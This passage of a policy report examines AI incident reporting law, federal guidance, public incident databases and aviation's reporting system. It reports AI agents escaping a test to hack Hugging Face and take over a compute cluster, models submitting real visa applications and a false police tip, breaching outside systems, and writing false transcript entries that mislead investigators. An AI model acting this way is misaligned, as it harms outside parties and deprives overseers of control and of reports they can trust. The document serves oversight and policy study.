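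The Commission also had little power at the time. Developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

Article 73 would not have applied, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market. It will matter more for ordinary harms. If the provider of the supermarket's job-applicant ranker learned in 2028 that the ranker had unlawfully marked down women, it would probably have 15 days to tell the regulator, as long as the law covers that version. No American law in the table covers that kind of harm.

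### When did the developer know?

Almost all the deadlines run from the moment a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI could reasonably give several discovery dates. If SB 53 had covered the attack and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it compared records with Hugging Face, its report would have been due by 4 August. If OpenAI discovered it on 27 June, when on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board, the report would have been due by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A 72-hour deadline starting on 27 June would have ended on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. But a definition based on harm would not have required a report on 27 June, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed.

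Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 are a simpler example of the same problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In the first, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

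In the second, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. The police criticised what they described as a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Almost all of that delay came before detection. Once Anthropic knew, it probably took two weeks at most to notify the police. It might well have met a 15-day deadline, though it might have missed a 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have shortened the roughly two months in which Anthropic did not know what its model had done. A developer with poor monitoring can easily comply with these deadlines because it discovers incidents late or never.

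Neither event seems reportable under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and submitting a form to the wrong website does not obviously involve deceiving the developer. The EU's definition does not fit them much better. A false police tip could cause serious harm by leading to the arrest of an innocent person, but a tip that police discard would probably not count as a serious incident. Anthropic therefore disclosed the events mostly by choice, which is to its credit, but another company could lawfully have said nothing.

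Other developers have taken longer to report incidents after detecting them. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A firm deadline running from detection would have helped in both cases, if the law had covered them.

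OpenAI has since announced its own reporting framework, which it published in September along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Because the framework is voluntary, the company decides what qualifies.

### The federal practices

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a broader definition on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls such systems "super intelligence" (SI), the current administration's term for advanced AI.

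An SI control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. It counts even if no one outside the company is affected. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agent's actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident, although the company may have an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

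This definition fits the recent cases much better than the statutory definitions do. It plainly covers the Hugging Face attack and probably covers the visa applications. A footnote gives unauthorised communications with outside parties as an example, and the police tip fits that example. The definition may also cover what an OpenAI team saw in late May, when agents had gained some unauthorised internet access but had not yet attacked anyone.

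The practices also cover near misses, where the risk of a control incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. Suppose an agent finds a working password for another company's server and writes that it plans to log in, but a monitor shuts it down before it does. The developer has learned that its agents can find such passwords and are inclined to use them, even though nobody has lost anything.

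The main weakness is the word "significant". Agents routinely ignore small parts of their instructions, and the agencies have left a scale for incident severity to future work. Until one exists, each company has to decide for itself which incidents are significant, much as New York employers decide whether the hiring law covers their software.

Hoefer explains that the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write a report. They also ask developers to strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. Following that last practice after the alert of 27 June would have required OpenAI to stop the test. The agencies also want developers to create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. A police department that receives a strange tip, or a company that finds unfamiliar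 agents on its servers, would then know whom to contact.

Notification consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. Developers can report incidents and near misses to all three agencies, but they face no penalty if they don't. The practices also include no way for outsiders to check whether a company follows them.

More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among areas for future work.

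### What the White House has set up

The practices appeared the day after the first formal meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created in the autumn to advise on AI. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In its first action, it told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The order came after a State Department spokesman described the visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it cannot fine a company for it.

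At the meeting on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar events. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force's 120-day period runs until 12 February 2027.

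Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a second meeting on 12 November. The task force also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Those operators would usually be the victims of an incident, so protecting them would not make AI developers more candid. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that the task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, but that the November discussion produced no rule or new legal protection.

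On 3 December, the task force's leaders and six AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord that the companies had signed in September (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Auditors with enough access could find incidents that a company failed to report, which would be an advance, but the companies will choose the auditors.

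As of early December 2026, the federal government has told developers to report incidents, put an official in charge of designing the process, and published voluntary guidance. It does not appear to have published a required form, a deadline or a penalty.

It is also unclear who would receive the reports. Staff at NIST's AI centre, which helped write the practices, have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes concerns about the centre's independence. CISA is not on the task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. A developer may hesitate to send an agency an embarrassing report without knowing who else will read it.

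### Seven proposed changes

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations in September in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves. None of these incidents seems to have become public through existing reporting laws. The table pairs each recommendation with a fact from the Hugging Face case.

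| GovAI's recommendation | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's staff knew about the message board two weeks before the attack |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The attack happened during a test, mostly with an unreleased model |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The terms of the outside inquiry excluded OpenAI's safeguards |
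| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI gave investigators exact times for only 20 actions |
| Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports | OpenAI's first public statement left out the early signs |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server |

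The recommendation on near misses would probably have made the most difference, because only it could have brought in an outsider before the attack. But a report on 30 June would have helped only if someone competent had read it within eleven days and had been able to make OpenAI stop. No state office has clearly shown that it could do that.

### How wide should the duty be?

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring duty is the best part of the proposal because it is the only measure in these legal proposals that directly addresses late detection.

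OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is much narrower. It covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack, which happened shortly before OpenAI proposed the law, would qualify. The visa applications and the police tip would not, because anyone can submit those forms. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own computing cluster on 19 July would not qualify either, because OpenAI is not a third party.

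Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to also cover open models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer would see such a worm in its logs, because the models run on other people's machines. This is a serious gap, but it is unclear who would file the report. The person running the worm would not, so the duty would have to fall on victims or on the companies that host and distribute agents.

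One reasonable objection to wider reporting duties is that they could produce too many reports. A regulator could manage the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI, given that the US road-safety regulator handles thousands of crash reports, but near misses would presumably be far more common. The number of reports also depends on how the law counts incidents. For example, the use of the message board by about 1,200 agents could count as one incident or 1,200.

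Another problem is that counting incidents penalises careful companies. A developer that monitors every test will report more incidents than one that monitors none, just as a robotaxi with better sensors records more crashes. If newspapers or customers treat the totals as a ranking, companies have a reason to monitor less. Requiring companies to monitor their tests would reduce this problem, and regulators could publish how much testing each company monitored alongside its number of incidents.

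Companies can also object that overlapping reporting laws are a burden. From January, a single serious event could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, with different forms and deadlines, while the engineers needed for those reports are still trying to contain it. Haste can also cause errors, as companies told the road-safety regulator. A short first notice on one common form, with details to follow, would answer most of this objection. There would still be the concern that detailed reports on unreleased models contain trade secrets and descriptions of security holes, which would make a government database attractive to thieves.

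These arguments support designing the duty carefully, and a severity scale would help with most of the concerns they raise. They give much weaker support to the present definitions, under which a year of AI agents hacking companies may produce no mandatory reports in California. The state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, could be nearly empty.

### Candid reports and lawsuits

The most useful incident reports also create the most legal risk for the companies that write them. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information.

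A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive to stay silent can be. Suppose a company expects lawsuits and fines to cost it L if an incident becomes known, and an extra penalty P if it turns out that the company failed to report it. Let q be the chance that outsiders would find out anyway. Reporting is cheaper when L is less than q(L + P), which means:

q > L / (L + P)

If L is $50 million and P is SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, reporting pays only when the chance of discovery is above 98%. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, so reporting would pay whenever the chance of discovery is above about 8%. If California kept its $1 million penalty but offered a safe harbour (legal protection for companies that report) that cut the cost of a reported incident to $10 million, reporting would pay when the chance of discovery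 was above about 20%.

The numbers are invented, and real companies also worry about their reputations and about employees who might go to the authorities. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. But the example suggests that if California wants reports of incidents that nobody else has noticed, it needs much larger penalties, some kind of protection, or both.

Deciding what a safe harbour should protect is harder. Suppose a developer's agents break into a hospital's computers and the hospital has to cancel operations. If the law shields the developer from liability because it filed a report, the hospital bears the cost of the developer's mistake. A narrower protection would only prevent others from using the report, including the engineers' analysis, as evidence. The hospital could still sue and demand the developer's logs and messages.

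Aviation has had a working system for reporting mistakes for decades. Pilots report to NASA, and the aviation regulator does not use those reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The regulator also waives the penalty for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots trust the system partly because NASA is not the regulator. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for those who report. It keeps incident reports from the public, but the Office of Emergency Services can pass them to other state agencies, and the law does not bar the attorney general from using them.

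The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about digital threats. EconoTimes reports that it is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. The law was written for sharing signs of an attack, such as a malicious file or address, and would not be well suited to a developer's account of how its own agents escaped.

There is still little evidence for protecting AI developers that report incidents, which is a good reason to run a pilot, as GovAI suggests, before making permanent rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents without such protection. But these are only the incidents that became public, some of them because outsiders had found them first.

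Any safe harbour should protect only prompt and honest reports, and a company should lose the protection if its report leaves out something important that it knew. If the law had protected Cruise's crash report unconditionally, the company would have faced much lighter consequences for leaving out the dragging.

If a safe harbour had barred California's attorney general from using OpenAI's admissions in his lawsuit against the company, he would have had to build the case from logs and messages that he has so far been unable to get. Protecting reports would be fair to victims and regulators only if developers also had to preserve the underlying records and produce them on demand, so legislators should not adopt GovAI's recommendation on safe harbours without its recommendation on preserving data.

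## Public databases of AI incidents

California, New York and the EU do not require officials to publish individual AI incident reports, so outsiders learn about most incidents from the press or company announcements. Two free databases collect this material. Human editors run one, and language models do most of the work on the other.

### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a news article or other report, and an editor decides whether it belongs. Reports of the same event share an incident number. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, including 148 added since the start of May (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

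Editors also look for incidents themselves. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, saw reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, so he read more of the local press and went back through older coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors happened to research and do not measure how often harm occurs in a place.

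The other database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly wealthy countries. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a nearly automatic process. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day by event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. An incident has led to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly do so. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. Finally, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

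The hazard category in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is very broad. Of nine entries dated 2 December 2026, five reported a warning or advice. One covered Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction, and another covered the Greek prime minister's talk to students about fake videos. The monitor then held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, twelve times the AI Incident Database's July figure, but that total is not a count of harms. It had grown by about 2,500, or roughly 33 a day, since mid-September, when the OECD listed 17,048.

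It is unclear how often a person would agree with the models' labels. The OECD's description of its method gives no figure, and there seems to be no published study that measures disagreement between people or models classifying these events. The AI Incident Database has built its own classification tool with language models, but its case for the tool depends on the quality being acceptable. Even a high agreement rate would not show that the labels are reliable, because so few events qualify. Two classifiers that each picked 30 events out of 1,000 at random would still agree on about 94% of the 1,000.

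### One attack in both databases

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents appears in both databases.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | One, with 12 reports attached | At least ten, dated 21 July to 6 September |
| Date of the attack | 11 July | 11–13 July in one entry, 22 July in another |
| Similar cases at other companies | A separate entry for a case at Anthropic | One entry that combines OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic |
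| Who wrote the summary | Not stated, but the entry names its editor | A language model |

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that the attackers had moved through its systems over the previous weekend, so the editor of Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database used that Saturday as the incident date. The editor's notes give this reasoning, and readers can check it against both companies' statements, which are among the reports attached to the entry.

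The monitor's entries contradict each other. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) has the right dates, but OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) puts the escape on 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced its role. Two entries from 28 July differ on the other victims. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) lists four more platforms, while OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) mentions only a customer account at one company. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) states that no agents left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with an attack on anyone else.

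The duplicates arise because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. News about this attack continued for weeks, and OpenAI's later pause in development got its own entry, OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The monitor can also undercount. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combined three companies' cases, whereas the AI Incident Database gave a separate number to the Anthropic case, in which a model compromised a real company's application during a test.

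Human-edited databases are therefore better for counting incidents. The monitor can count a famous attack ten times, but a wrongful arrest that one newspaper covers for a day only once. The monitor is faster and covers more events, and it may be good enough for finding events that a researcher then reads about elsewhere.

### Looking for governance in press reports

Mumtaz and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study whether companies' controls were visible when their systems failed. They started with 1,365 incidents, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governing AI systems in use (1,123), and excluded malicious misuse and pure misinformation (568). In two more rounds of review, they removed scams, copyright disputes and other poor fits, which left 480.

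Software then searched the reports for keywords such as "recall" or "shutdown", which it treated as signs that a company had withdrawn a system. It also used the database's structured fields, including how the incident came to light. It checked each incident against the applicable provisions of the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a voluntary risk management framework from NIST. For each provision, it rated the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

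| Provision | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after sale (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reporting of serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it applied to |
| Continuous monitoring (NIST) | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Withdrawal of the system (NIST) | Evidence of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Evidence in 0.4% |

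Companies therefore left far more public evidence of reacting to harm than of monitoring for it. In 48.8% of incidents, alignment with the NIST framework as a whole was high, mostly because of withdrawals. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents. The study rated 3.7% of these compliant and 4.1% non-compliant, and found too little evidence to judge the other 92.2%. Forty-seven incidents (9.8%) were non-compliant under at least two of the three regimes.

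These figures do not show that companies obey the GDPR better than the AI Act. When a report lacked relevant information, the study seems mostly to have rated the incident as non-compliant under Article 72 but as having insufficient evidence under the GDPR. No company in the sample could have broken Article 72, because it will not apply in practice until December 2027. Mumtaz and colleagues state that their ratings are not legal judgments, and they leave it to future research to check the software's ratings against those of experts.

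Their most striking result is that 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring were rated at least partially compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that 24 is a small number and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that the software used the method of detection as part of its Article 72 rating, so incidents caught by a company's own monitoring were likely to score well by definition. The reported p-value (below 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it does not correct for this circularity in the rating.

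If a news story does not mention a control, that is also weak evidence that the control did not exist. A journalist writing about a man arrested after a false face match has little reason to mention a data protection assessment, and may have no way to find out about one. If half of the organisations had done an assessment and reporters mentioned 1 in 100 of those assessments, they would appear in 0.5% of incidents, about what the study found. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, someone coding the first news stories in July would have found no sign that OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, because the company did not describe those alerts publicly until August.

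### What a rising count can mean

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. AI may well be causing more harm overall, but many more people are also using it. Without a measure of use, readers cannot tell from the count whether each use has become more dangerous.

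Press attention also affects the number of incidents recorded. A newspaper that hires an AI reporter will publish stories it would have missed before. The OECD tries to allow for this by also showing incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. But it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

Changes in method can also create trends. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models, and it is still relabelling earlier entries, so comparisons across that date are unreliable for now. The AI Incident Database keeps adding old events, so figures for past years change, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 108 from November to January, according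 to Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The Kosovo search alone could account for more than a third of that increase.

The mix of harms in these databases is no more reliable than the total. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's summer roundup, 25 concerned political influence and only five concerned employment, pricing and other economic harms. A fake video of a president is public from the start and easy to show on television, while the supermarket's rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her. The press is also unlikely to hear about a failure that a company fixes quietly or settles in confidence.

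Coverage also shifts over time. An OECD analysis of the monitor's data sorted incidents into 14 themes and found that some had a growing share of coverage, while others had come and gone or declined. Harm can continue even after news coverage of it declines.

### Reports from the people involved

Aviation now has a way to learn about mistakes that are never reported in the news. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

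The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union argued that the information could not go to the regulator. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with FAA funding.

Anyone can send a report, though most come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and the date stamp as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. After removing other identifying details, it destroys the original report.

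The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for many inadvertent violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. The waiver does not apply if the pilot had another violation in the previous five years or if the event reveals a lack of competence.

By its fiftieth anniversary, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA says the reports also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts distractions during critical parts of a flight. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

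NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, and a warning may go unheeded. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Good Morning America found that pilots had been filing reports of close calls with helicopters there for years. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had safety data showing repeated close encounters and did not act in time.

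The reports cannot give accident rates either. Filing is voluntary, some groups are much keener to file than others, and NASA does not verify the reports. For these reasons the FAA advises against using the data for trends. The pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, so the 39% fall in reports that year, from 107,879 to 65,656, does not show that flying became safer. When the number recovered to about 106,000 in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That interpretation is reasonable, though the 2023 total was slightly below the 2019 total.

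A similar system for AI could take reports from an engineer who saw a colleague skip a safety test, or a nurse who noticed a chatbot giving wrong doses. Removing identities would be harder than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of frontier developers. A report that 1,200 agents had set up a message board would identify OpenAI even without naming it. Because NASA destroys the original reports, its method is much better suited to learning from mistakes than to holding anyone responsible for them.

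### Open models, agents and a common form

In their October 2026 memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that the Act's computing power threshold cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. A small model with access to a company's bank account can do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. However, a regulator can estimate computing power before release, while a model's tools may change from one day to the next. It might be best to keep the threshold for developers and add separate duties for those who deploy agents.

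Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to extend along the whole supply chain so that it covers open models. They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Many of the companies using these tools have never dealt with an AI regulator, so the memo's call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper seems sensible. Matias and Zhang also ask for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

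They also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. The false entries in OpenAI's transcripts show that the worry is realistic.

The OECD published a common format for reporting AI incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), so the memo's statement that no standards exist for AI incidents is slightly too strong. Perset, Aranda and Rispal drew up 88 possible questions from four existing schemes, including both incident databases, and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the schemes, and the other 19 filled gaps. Governments can adopt the format for mandatory or voluntary reports, and the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly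 to its monitor.

Only seven of the 29 items are required: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the name and version of the system are optional. A report could therefore be complete under this format and still be impossible to match to an entry in a model registry or a company's logs.

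This leniency is reasonable because a rejected job applicant may not know which product ranked her, and she couldn't complete a form that required a version number. But the form already asks whether the person reporting works for the organisation that built the system. Governments could make the version and date compulsory for that organisation's staff and leave them optional for everyone else. The OECD expressly allows such changes.

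The format also has no item for when the organisation discovered the incident, although most legal deadlines run from that date. It has no item for which logs the organisation has kept either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers and deployers of AI agents should retain and give investigators on request.
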